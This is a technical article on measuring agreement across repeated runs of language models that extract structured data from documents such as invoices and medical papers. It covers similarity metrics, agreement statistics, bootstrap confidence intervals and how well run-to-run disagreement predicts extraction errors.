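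Order sometimes matters, as in a list of steps or a ranking. Zhao and colleagues reduce each record to triples of path, field name and value, and score the overlap with Jaccard similarity. For tables, the path includes the row number, so a missing row changes the path of every value in the rows after it. In the example with the missing toner, only the two values in the first row would match, and the score would be 2/16, or 0.125. They argue that programs receiving the data often rely on position, but this method would be a bad choice for finding extraction errors in an invoice.

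Alignment can also pair items that don't correspond, since it searches for the pairing with the least disagreement. If run A omits the desk and run B omits the toner, the algorithm may pair A's toner with B's desk and report one item with two wrong values, when each run has missed an item. Limiting how much paired items can differ prevents this. Where items have a reliable identifier, such as a product code, it is safer to align on that alone and then compare the other fields.

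### STED, an edit distance for whole records

Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services combine all these steps into one number. They treat a JSON record as a tree, with the record at the top, its fields as branches, and the values at the ends. Each edit that inserts, deletes or changes a node has a weight, and the tree edit distance is the lowest total weight of edits that turns one tree into another. In the simplest form every edit has a weight of 1, so replacing "Ltd" with "Limited" adds as much to the distance as replacing the correct total with a wrong one.

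STED, which stands for Semantic Tree Edit Distance, makes the cost of a change depend on how different the two nodes are:

change cost = *w*ₛ × structural difference + *w*꜀ × content difference

The two weights set how much structure and content matter. STED compares field names by their embeddings, after converting names such as userName and user_name to the same words. It also compares text values by embeddings, but requires numbers to be equal. At each level of the tree, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the branches, so their order doesn't matter. The algorithm becomes slow for long lists, and Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring*, the software published with the paper, recommends a greedy method for lists of more than 30 items. This method picks the closest remaining pair each time and can miss the best overall pairing.

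STED then turns the cost into a similarity between 0 and 1. If the two nodes have *n*₁ and *n*₂ branches, and *d* is the total cost of the paired branches, then

STED = 1 − min(1, (*d* + 0.1 × |*n*₁ − *n*₂|) / max(*n*₁, *n*₂))

With the weight of 0.1, missing items barely lower the score. In his own implementation of STED, mokhld describes a weight of 0 as ignoring extra items and a weight of 1 as applying the full penalty. On that reading, the Acme lists with and without the toner score 0.98, and a run that returned only the paper, missing the other four lines, would score 0.92. The score stays at 0.9 or above however many items are missing, as long as the remaining ones match. The weight should be much higher for long documents, where lost rows are one of the main risks.

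Wang and colleagues tested STED on 2,400 synthetic variants of existing JSON records. In most tests, they changed 10% to 100% of a record's field names or values. The scores below are averages, except for the first row, which covers only records with every field renamed.

| Change to the record | STED | BERTScore | DeepDiff, a rule-based comparison tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields renamed, same meaning | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.913 |
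| Fields moved into a nested group | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.781 |
| Values paraphrased | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.805 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.799 |

STED is the best at detecting changes in structure. But constrained decoding already prevents a model from renaming or regrouping fields, so the last two rows matter most for a company that enforces a schema. In those rows, STED lowers the score by less than 0.03 when the meaning changes. This difference is larger than for the other tools but still small, and a single wrong total in a record of forty fields could easily go undetected. STED is more useful for testing whether a model keeps to a format than for finding misread values.

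### A consistency score that can reward disagreement

To summarise several runs, the paper first defines consistency as the mean similarity over all pairs of runs. Later it defines a different consistency score, based on how much the similarities vary. If σ is their standard deviation, and σₘₐₓ is the standard deviation of an equally large set in which half the values are 0 and half are 1, then

score = (1 / (1 + 2σ/σₘₐₓ))²⁰

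This formula depends only on the spread of the similarities, not their level. If every pair of runs has a similarity of 0.2, the standard deviation is zero and the consistency score is 1, the same as for five identical records. If four of five runs are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them, six of the ten pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0.8. In that case σ is about 0.098 and σₘₐₓ is 0.5, so the consistency score is about 0.001.

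| Five runs | Mean similarity | Score from the standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Four identical, the fifth at 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.82 |

The deviation-based score ranks the two cases in the wrong order. The last column uses the formula from mokhld's library, which also penalises variation but starts from the mean, so it ranks them correctly.

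The paper's comparison of six models probably used the deviation-based score. Wang and colleagues ran each task ten times at each of nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score for structure over 80 test cases was 0.988, which is what 79 scores of 1 and one score of 0 would give. A formula that falls so steeply typically produces all-or-nothing scores like these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, which fell from 0.717 at temperature 0.1 to 0.581 at 0.9, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.519 to 0.334. The ranking may still be roughly right, since runs that are all equally unlike each other are probably rare. But 50 of the 80 tasks asked the model to write quiz questions, and two runs can produce different questions that are both good, so the scores are weak evidence about errors in extraction.

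The README of the published software shows a function that returns a "consistency_coefficient" but doesn't give the formula. It also describes a newer evaluator, which separately reports the share of runs that parse and the mean pairwise similarity of those runs. If every pair has a similarity of 0.2, the reported mean is 0.2. Anyone using the software to compare extraction runs should use the newer evaluator, and check which formula produced any score from the older function.

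### How strict to be

Using a model to judge whether answers match can work better than strict text comparison, but better matching may not be the only reason. Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025), in *Noise or Nuance*, had the small model Qwen3 8B fill gaps in a knowledge base from memory, for example by naming the countries that border a given country. They kept an answer only if it appeared at least twice among the candidates. In one version, a program counted identical strings, while in the other, Qwen3 8B decided which answers were the same, so "NYC" and "New York City" could count together. Precision is the share of kept answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that were kept.

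| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.152 | 0.101 | 0.310 |
| Counting identical strings | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.290 |
| Consensus judged by the model | 0.205 | 0.147 | 0.341 |

String counting did slightly worse than no filter at all. The model's consensus did better, but its recall also rose from 0.310 to 0.341, which can't happen if a filter only removes answers. Clay and colleagues suggest that the model may have added answers while merging the old ones. It may also have rewritten some names into the form the answer key used. In an extraction, an added value would be an error introduced by the check itself. Asking the judge only whether two given values mean the same thing, and never letting it write the merged value, removes that risk.

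Strict rules are a sensible starting point because their mistakes are easier to find. A false disagreement appears in the list of fields to check, where someone can recognise it and add "Ltd" to the table of equivalents, but a false agreement never appears there. There may also be few enough false disagreements to check by hand. Versteeg and colleagues had only 19 differences to read, and Clay and colleagues noticed that their model often used the same wording, punctuation and capitals when it repeated an answer.

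Some disagreements call for a change to the schema instead of the matching rule. When Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, they ran several extraction systems on the same documents and looked at why the results differed. If more than one reading of a field was defensible, they rewrote its description, adding format requirements or hints about where to look, and ran the systems again until the results converged. When only one was, they treated the difference as a model's mistake and had a reviewer check the page.

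## Measuring agreement across runs

Once a matching rule has grouped a field's equivalent values, agreement can be measured by counting the runs in each group. In the Acme example, four of the five runs returned a total of £1,250.00 and one returned £1,520.00. The company could report that the runs were not unanimous, that 60% of the pairs of runs agreed, or that 80% of the runs returned the most common value. All three are correct, and studies call any of them "agreement" or "consistency", so a published figure is hard to interpret without its formula and the number of runs.

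### Four ways to describe one field

Suppose a company makes *N* runs, and *n*ᵥ of them return the value *v* for a field. The strictest statistic is unanimity. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, call it the total agreement rate:

TAR@N = items on which all *N* runs match / all items

Atil and colleagues calculate the agreement rate in two versions. TARr@N compares the raw responses character by character, and TARa@N compares only the answers that a program has parsed from them. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different under TARr@N but the same under TARa@N. TARr@N is the relevant measure for an auditor who needs to reproduce an output exactly. TARa@N shows how often the data would have been the same whichever of the *N* runs the company had kept. Identical texts contain identical answers, so TARa@N should never be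 lower than TARr@N, and if it is, that points to a mistake in the parsing or the reporting. Atil and colleagues have one such case in their results, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 95.6% for answers and 97.2% for raw text.

Mean pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that match:

*A* = Σᵥ *n*ᵥ(*n*ᵥ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

For the Acme total, this is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. It estimates the probability that two new runs would return the same value.

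The majority share is the largest *n*ᵥ divided by *N*. It estimates how likely a single run is to return the most common value. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a flip rate, which is 1 minus the majority share.

Entropy measures how widely the runs are spread over different values, in bits:

*H* = −Σᵥ (*n*ᵥ/*N*) log₂(*n*ᵥ/*N*)

It is 0 when all runs match and log₂ *N* when no two runs do.

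| How five runs divide | Unanimous | Pairwise agreement | Majority share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4–1 | No | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | No | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | No | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.37 |

The last two rows have the same majority share, but a person checking the field has to consider two candidate values in one case and three in the other. Pairwise agreement and entropy both reflect that difference. Entropy is useful for ranking fields from most to least scattered, although few readers will have an intuition for 0.97 bits. Pairwise agreement is easier to explain and has another advantage when studies use different numbers of runs.

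### Why the number of runs matters

If each run has a 95% chance of returning one value for a field and a 5% chance of returning a single alternative, two runs will match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), since they can match on either value. The chance that all runs match falls as runs are added.

| Runs | Expected pairwise agreement | Probability of unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
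| 3 | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 35.8% |

The model is equally stable in every row. A study that reports 60% unanimity over ten runs and one that reports 90% over two runs may have measured the same behaviour, so a unanimity figure should always be reported with the number of runs, *N*. Expected pairwise agreement doesn't change with the number of runs, though extra runs make the estimate less noisy.

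A company that has made ten runs can still compare its results with those of a study that used five, by taking every possible set of five runs from the ten and calculating the share that are unanimous. If nine of the ten runs agree on a field, 126 of the 252 possible sets are unanimous, so five-run unanimity for that field is 50%.

The majority share and entropy also depend on *N*, because the values from a few runs tend to be more concentrated than the distribution they are drawn from. If two values are equally likely, the true share of each is 0.5, but the average majority share is 0.75 with three runs and 0.69 with five. The true entropy is 1 bit, but the average entropy measured with five runs is 0.83 bits.

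Unanimity also falls as a record gets longer. If a record has twenty independent fields and each is unanimous 99% of the time, the whole record is unanimous only 81.8% of the time (0.99²⁰). Real fields depend on one another, so the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It would be 80% if no two disagreements fell in the same record, and 99% if they all fell in the same 1% of records, perhaps because those were bad scans. Counting the unanimous records directly is safer than calculating the figure from the rates for each field.

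### Ten runs at temperature 0

Atil and colleagues made an early systematic study of this variation. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. The results below are for GPT-4o, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

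| Task | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Same answer in all ten runs (TARa@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordering three objects | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Surface variation accounts for most of the gap between the columns and almost all of the disagreement on the easier tasks. On accounting and mathematics, the answers themselves changed. Mixtral-8x7B was the least stable model on college mathematics, giving the same answer in all ten runs for only 7% of questions.

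These percentages are poor guides to how a current model would handle an invoice. The models are old, and answering a mathematics question takes more working out than copying an invoice number. The ten-run requirement also makes the figures look worse than a two-run comparison would. The study's method and the size of the gap between text and answers are more useful.

### Agreement by chance

Runs can agree often simply because one answer is common. If a model answered "no" at random to 90% of documents, without reading any of them, two runs would still match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of runs, corrects for this:

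κ = (*Ā* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ),  where *A*ₑ = Σᵥ *p*ᵥ²

*Ā* is the pairwise agreement averaged over all documents, and *p*ᵥ is the share of answers across all documents and runs that are *v*. Kappa measures how much more the runs agree than they would if the model assigned the same mix of labels without regard to the documents.

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on a yes/no field in a JSON record. GPT-4 Turbo classified 1,017 hospital admission notes by whether the patient had recently lived in a care facility, once a day for five consecutive days at temperature 0. Kappa was 0.98, and accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 97.9%. Only 7.5% of the patients had lived in a facility, and the model answered yes for about 9% of notes, so chance alone would have produced about 83%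 agreement. A kappa of 0.98 therefore means that about 99.7% of pairs of answers for the same note matched. Allowing for rounding, the answer changed at least once for between four and eleven notes.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement stops working when a field almost always has the same value. Suppose a British company extracts the currency from 100 invoices five times each, and every answer is GBP. Agreement is perfect, but chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. If one run instead returns USD for one invoice, kappa is defined but slightly below zero.

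| Field, over 100 invoices and five runs | Pairwise agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, GBP every time | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| Currency, with USD once | 99.6% | 99.6% | −0.002 |
| Payment method, half card and half transfer, with one stray answer | 99.6% | 50.0% | 0.99 |

The currency and payment fields each have one stray answer in 500. Their kappas differ because the invoices vary in payment method but not in currency. Kappa is low for currency because all the invoices are in GBP, so they give no evidence that the model can tell one currency from another. The value of −0.002 does not mean that the currency field is unreliable.

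The same thing happens with human raters. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, and two tax-law experts scored the summaries from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, the experts gave identical scores to 78.6% of 28 issues and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if, for example, both experts gave 22 issues a 5 and split between 4 and 5 on the other six, with the first expert giving the 4 on two of them and the second on four. Chance agreement would then be 80.6%, slightly more than the experts' actual agreement. On another criterion, both experts gave every issue a 5, and kappa was undefined. Piccioli and colleagues prefer the statistic Gwet's AC2 in such cases because it is more stable when one rating dominates.

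Nearly every document has a different invoice number and total, so for these fields chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is almost the same as pairwise agreement. Kappa is worth calculating only for category fields with several common labels, and even there it should appear next to pairwise agreement.

### Agreement between lists

For a field that contains a list, the F1 score between two runs measures how closely their items match. Piccioli and colleagues ran their extraction twice on 50 judgments at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and had an expert match the extracted issues by content. The first run found 78 issues, the second found 83, and 63 were the same, which gives an F1 of 78.3% (2 × 63 / (78 + 83)). The two runs divided 30 of the 50 judgments into the same issues.

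The expert then compared the legal citations within the 63 shared issues. One run listed 233 citations and the other 259, with an F1 of 73.2%, and in seven of the issues the runs had no citation in common. The two human experts had agreed much more closely. On 20 judgments that both had annotated, their F1 was 88.1% for issues and 97.1% for citations.

| Comparison | F1 on issues | F1 on citations |
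|---|---|---|
| Human expert with human expert | 88.1% | 97.1% |
| Model with human expert | 72.7–83.6% | 73.8–74.8% |
| Model run with model run | 78.3% | 73.2% |

The gap on citations is probably smaller than it looks. The comparison used the model's raw output, before a filter that removes invented citations, and different runs invent different ones. The experts also had an easier task, because they all listed citations for the model's wording of an issue. The two runs often worded a shared issue differently, and the wording affects which citations are relevant. The gap on issues doesn't have this problem, because the experts listed the issues independently.

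Pooling all the items to calculate one F1 score gives more weight to documents with long lists, while averaging the scores of individual documents gives each document the same weight. For example, when Piccioli and colleagues compared the model with experts, it found 75.5% of the experts' issues in the pooled count but an average of 89.1% per judgment, because it missed a larger share of the issues in judgments that had many.

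With more than two runs, one can average the F1 over all pairs of runs or count the items that appear in every run. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) counted items in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*. They had ChatGPT-5.5 read patients' records and draft a checklist of cost questions for doctors to discuss before a knee replacement. For 24 patients, experts had listed 180 items that the checklists should cover. Three runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of them. Of the 180 items, 126 (70%) appeared in all three runs, 45 appeared in one or two, and nine appeared in none.

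### Stable averages and changing values

In that study, the three coverage rates were within about one percentage point of each other, although a quarter of the items appeared in some runs but not others. Any average can stay nearly the same while individual values change, because gains and losses cancel. For example, if the first run makes ten errors in 100 fields, and the second corrects five of them but makes five new ones, both runs score 90% even though ten values have changed.

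Ma and colleagues found the same pattern on a simpler task, in which ChatGPT-5.5 decided whether each of 17 risk factors was present in each patient's record. The F1 against the experts' labels was 0.893, 0.896 and 0.904 in the three runs, but 24 of the 408 labels (5.9%) were not the same in all three.

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 read the titles and abstracts of 1,131 papers and decide which to keep for a review of research on human gaze. Two runs with the same procedure each kept between 82% and 83% of the 316 papers known to be eligible. A table of average results would show almost no difference between the runs, but they made different decisions on 94 papers. Of these, 29 were eligible papers that only one run had kept, so whether nearly one in ten of the eligible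 papers entered the review depended on which run the researchers used.

Atil and colleagues report agreement across runs alongside accuracy by counting the questions a model answers correctly in at least one run and those it answers correctly in every run. On college mathematics, GPT-4o's median accuracy over ten runs was 69%. It was right at least once on 88% of the questions and right every time on 44%, so on another 44% it was right in some runs and wrong in others.

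Counting correct answers still misses a change from one wrong value to another. If the Acme total is 1,520.00 in one run and 1,205.00 in the next, and both are wrong, accuracy is the same even though the field is unstable. Fang and colleagues therefore count changes in the answer separately from changes in correctness. They studied diffusion language models, which refine a text over several steps instead of writing it token by token, and mostly compared runs with different settings rather than identical runs. In one test, a model's accuracy stayed at 73.48% when the GPUs changed, but an average of 0.63% of the answers differed between pairs of configurations.

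A company looking for random errors should therefore compare the values themselves, not the scores.

### Why more runs don't replace more documents

Five runs over 50 invoices with 20 fields each produce 5,000 values, but those values come from only 50 invoices. An invoice's layout, print quality and oddities can affect all the values extracted from it, so treating the values as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

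Suppose the runs agree on 95% of the 1,000 fields. If the fields were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But the disagreement might all come from five bad scans in which half the fields vary, while the other 45 invoices are consistent. The estimate would then depend on how many bad scans happened to be in the sample, and the 95% interval would run from about 91% to 99%. Another twenty runs would give more detail about those five scans, but wouldn't help estimate how common bad scans are.

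Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, give a formula for this. If a test has *D* documents and *N* runs of each, the standard error of an average such as accuracy is

SE = σ × √[(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / (*N* × *D*)]

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that lies between documents and not between runs of the same document. If ρ is 0.8, going from one run to five narrows the interval by only 8%, and even an unlimited number of runs would narrow it by only 11%. Doubling the number of documents narrows it by 29%. If ρ is 0.1, five runs narrow it by 47%, so extra runs are well worth having. When Indeed compared two prompts on exam questions, ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.89 depending on the model and subject, so it is best to estimate it from a small trial.

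The formula is for accuracy, but agreement has the same limit. More runs give a better estimate of how consistent the model is on each document in the sample, but finding out how consistent it is on the rest requires sampling more documents.

The simplest way to get an interval that respects this is a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. The company picks documents at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. Some appear twice and others not at all. It keeps every field and every run of each chosen document, calculates the agreement rate, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In Python:

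```
import random

def interval(rates, repeats=5000):
    # rates: one agreement rate per document,
    # averaged over its fields and pairs of runs
    means = []
    for _ in range(repeats):
        sample = random.choices(rates, k=len(rates))
        means.append(sum(sample) / len(sample))
    means.sort()
    return means[int(0.025 * repeats)], means[int(0.975 * repeats)]
```

This works for unanimity, pairwise agreement, majority share and entropy because they are all averages over documents. Kappa and pooled F1 are not such averages, so the program has to recalculate them from the chosen documents' values each time.

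Resampling the runs as well as the inputs is a mistake. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs and five runs, resampling only the inputs gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time, while resampling both gave intervals about 30% wider than necessary. The problem is worse for agreement, because the same run can be drawn twice and will then agree with itself. With five runs, a fifth of the pairs would compare a run with itself, and a true agreement rate of 90% would come out at about 92%.

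The bootstrap understates uncertainty when the sample contains no disagreement. If the runs agree on all 50 invoices, they also agree in every resample, so the interval is 100% to 100%. But if the runs disagreed on 6% of the company's invoices, a random sample of 50 would include none of those invoices about 5% of the time. Full agreement on 50 invoices therefore means that the runs are likely to disagree on fewer than about 6% of the company's invoices.

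Repeated values can also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 839 records with 28,257 fields. Many records described the same kind of experiment and shared the same values, so there were only 1,875 distinct combinations of experiment type, field and value. Similarly, if a company gets most of its invoices from three suppliers and wants to know how the model will handle a new one, it should resample suppliers instead of invoices, though three suppliers provide very little evidence.

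### Which fields vary most

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of fields from the same 36 medical studies. The background fields described each study's design, patients and treatment, and the outcome fields held results such as the number of deaths. The researchers extracted all the fields in each of three sessions, with the repeat sessions two to six weeks after the first.

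| Model | Consistency, background fields | Consistency, outcome fields |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 56.9% |

All three models were much less consistent on outcomes than on background fields. Most outcome errors were missing values, so a likely reason is that the models found a number in one session and overlooked it in another. Finding the right number of deaths means choosing among patient groups, time points and tables, while the study design usually appears in one place. The reviewers also judged background fields by their overall content and outcomes by their exact numbers, which may have widened the gap.

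The levels are less reliable than the contrast. The models are from 2024. The researchers used them through the models' websites, where they couldn't fix the temperature or version, so a change to a model between sessions would count as inconsistency. The outcome averages also cover only five clinical questions, and the 95% interval for Claude 3 Sonnet runs from 40.9% to 90.3%.

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, found a similar gradient with a newer setup. They ran DeepSeek-V3 eight times on one paper about a simulation of shop staff, asking 44 questions about the paper's use of data. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and, for all 28 pairs of runs, measured the cosine similarity between answers, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

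| Type of question | Number of questions | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as the paper's reference | 1 | 0.921 |
| Descriptive, such as which data the authors used | 23 | 0.750 |
| Evaluative, such as how good the reporting is | 5 | 0.586 |
| Explanatory, such as why they chose the data | 13 | 0.551 |

The other two questions asked for a yes or no. A similarity of 0.551 doesn't mean that the runs agreed 55% of the time. Two explanations can use different words and both be right, so wording accounts for some of the difference between the rows. The factual score also comes from a single question. Still, the lowest score, 0.355, was for a question that asks why something is missing or unused. Siebers and Frantz point out that papers are often vague about this, so the runs may have varied because the document had no clear answer.

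A conference abstract by Shree, Farraia and colleagues, *Stability of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, shows the difference between wording and substance more clearly. They extracted 29 variables from medical papers with the model's "creativity" set to 0. When one person ran the extraction twice in a day, between 80% and 100% of the variables matched. When one person in India and another in the Netherlands ran it on the same day, between 65.8% and 95.5% matched. Text fields on study design matched least often between the two people, at 50% to 90%, but accuracy hardly changed because the answers contained the same information in slightly different words. In numeric fields, the differences were errors, so a numeric field can have a more serious problem than a text field with a lower agreement rate.

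Even with one model and one set of documents, how often runs disagree depends heavily on what the model has to produce. For the 24 knee patients, ChatGPT-5.5 gave different answers across runs for 5.9% of the yes/no risk factors, and it covered 25% of the checklist items in some runs but not others. Checking a risk factor such as age over 75 only requires reading one number. For a checklist item, the model has to identify a condition, connect it to a likely cost and select it as worth mentioning, and the runs can diverge at each step. In the Slovak court judgments, runs likewise agreed more on the date a decision took effect than on the reason the police had stopped the driver.

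Fields tend to be stable when the document states the value once, in the form the schema asks for. They vary more when the model has to choose between several candidates, decide how many items belong in a list, or write an explanation. A single agreement rate for a whole schema therefore depends on the mix of fields. If nine fields agree 99% of the time and the tenth agrees 60% of the time, the average is about 95%. Adding more easy fields would raise the average without making the tenth field more stable.

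## How well disagreement predicts error

Once each field has an agreement score, the company can choose a threshold and flag every field below it as a possible error. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a version that uses words instead of numbers, in which a figure extracted from a study can have "high" confidence only if every run returned it, and "medium" if at least half of the runs did. Neither a score nor a confidence level shows how often the values that receive it are correct. To measure that, the company needs labelled documents, for which people have already recorded the correct values.

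### Scoring an error detector

Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled fields. It runs the extraction five times, keeps the most common value for each field, and sorts the fields by how many of the five runs gave that value.

| Majority share | Fields | Kept value right | Kept value wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 850 | 816 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 3 | 17 |

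If the company flags every field on which the runs disagreed, it flags 150 fields, of which 66 are wrong. The precision, or share of flagged fields that are wrong, is 44%. The recall, or share of all 100 errors that the flags catch, is 66%. Flagging only fields with a majority share of 0.6 or lower raises precision to 60% but cuts recall to 42%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.79. Errors that every run repeats limit the AUROC. If half of all errors are of this kind, it can't exceed 0.75.

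Precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If a detector flags 60% of wrong values and 5% of right ones, and 10% of all values are wrong, then 57% of the flagged values are errors. If a better model gets only 1% of values wrong and the detector works just as well, only 11% of the flagged values are errors. The people checking them will see mostly correct values and may conclude that the detector has stopped working.

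### What a majority share of 0.8 means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often values with that score are right, so that 80% of values with a score of 0.8 are right. A majority share may not be calibrated, because it estimates how often the model returns a value, not how often that value is correct. In the two examples below, four of five runs agree, and each field has only one plausible wrong value.

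| Field | How often a run is right | Majority share | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80% on every invoice | 0.8 | 98% |
| Due date | 80% on six invoices in ten, 20% on the other four | 0.8 | 60% |

For the total, a 4–1 split nearly always means that one run made an error. The correct value wins 4–1 on 41% of invoices and a wrong value on 0.6%. For the due date, the model usually reads the date in American order (month first) on four invoices in ten, and on those a 4–1 majority is nearly always wrong. The company can't tell from the majority share that a 4–1 result is less reliable for due dates, but a sample of labelled due dates would show it.

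Expected calibration error summarises such gaps. Values are grouped by score, and the error is the average difference between each group's average score and its accuracy, weighted by group size. For the 1,000 fields above, it is 0.052. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Mirror-Consistency* for majority shares over 20 answers to arithmetic word problems. On two sets of problems, it was 0.081 and 0.044 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 0.154 and 0.196 for Qwen-turbo, which tended to be right less often than its agreement suggested. Both models are old, but the difference between them is a reason to recheck how well scores match accuracy after changing models.

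A score can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If the company gave all 1,000 fields a score of 0.9, the calibration error would be zero, because 90% of the values are right. But the AUROC would be 0.5, because right and wrong values would have the same score.

A threshold also depends on the rule for comparing outputs. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a diagnostic system scored five runs by the similarity of their embeddings. At a threshold of 0.85, it kept 73.9% of cases with one embedding model and 62.6% with another, and accuracy was no higher in the larger set. A threshold copied from another study may therefore flag far more or far fewer fields than it did there.

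### From free-text answers to typed fields

Disagreement became popular as an error signal through research on invented facts in free text. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original answer. Most of the samples should contain a fact the model has learned, but they are likely to contradict an invented one or each other.

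Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it more widely in *Nature* in 2024. The method first groups answers that differ only in wording. A language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The method then calculates entropy over the groups instead of the individual texts.

Suppose five runs extract the due date of the Acme invoice and return "3 April 2026", "April 3rd, 2026", "the third of April 2026", "2026-04-03" and "4 March 2026". All five texts are different, so their entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five runs. The first four mean the same date, so grouping the answers by meaning splits them 4–1 and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. This calculation counts the answers in each group, while another version weights them by the probability that the model gave to each text.

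Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, argues that semantic entropy doesn't apply directly to extracted fields, because a field is right only if it matches the correct value exactly or almost exactly. The entropy calculation can still be used, though. Normalising dates and amounts is enough to group equivalent values, so only free-text fields need a model to compare meanings.

The reason for expecting runs to disagree when the model is wrong applies less well to extraction. When a model answers from memory, its answers vary if it hasn't learned the fact. In extraction, the answer is on the page, and Kumar points out that errors often come from an unreadable scan or an ambiguous layout, which the model may not detect. For example, if a smudged 1 looks like a 7, five runs can all return 7.

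### Direct tests on extraction

At least three studies, all from 2026, have tested whether disagreement between runs of a single model predicts errors in extracted data. In each study it predicted errors better than chance, but not strongly.

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, ran two models five times on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. They used temperature 0 for one run and 0.7 for the other four. Kumar, at the software company Perfios, ran GPT-4o five times at random temperatures between 0 and 1, on fields from the same collection of real invoices. Both studies compared the majority share with the model's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives for its own answer.

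| Documents | Model | AUROC, majority share | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices (Jin) | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.728 | 0.736 |
| Real invoices (Jin) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.660 | 0.702 |
| Synthetic invoices (Jin) | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Synthetic invoices (Jin) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.544 | 0.597 |
| Order forms (Jin) | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.629 | 0.597 |
| Order forms (Jin) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.560 | 0.550 |
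| Real invoices (Kumar) | GPT-4o | 0.744 | 0.692 |

The majority share did better in three of seven rows and took five times as many runs. Kumar's test set had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong, so his gap of 0.05 could be due to chance. Agreement had a clearer advantage in calibration in his study, where its expected calibration error was 0.075, against 0.163 for stated confidence.

Jin and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors that all five runs repeated. Their models' values matched the answer key on only 52% to 64% of fields, which is low for mostly printed documents. Some of these mismatches may have occurred because the prompt and the answer key defined a field differently. Every run would repeat such a mismatch, so a company with clearer definitions might get better results from the same method.

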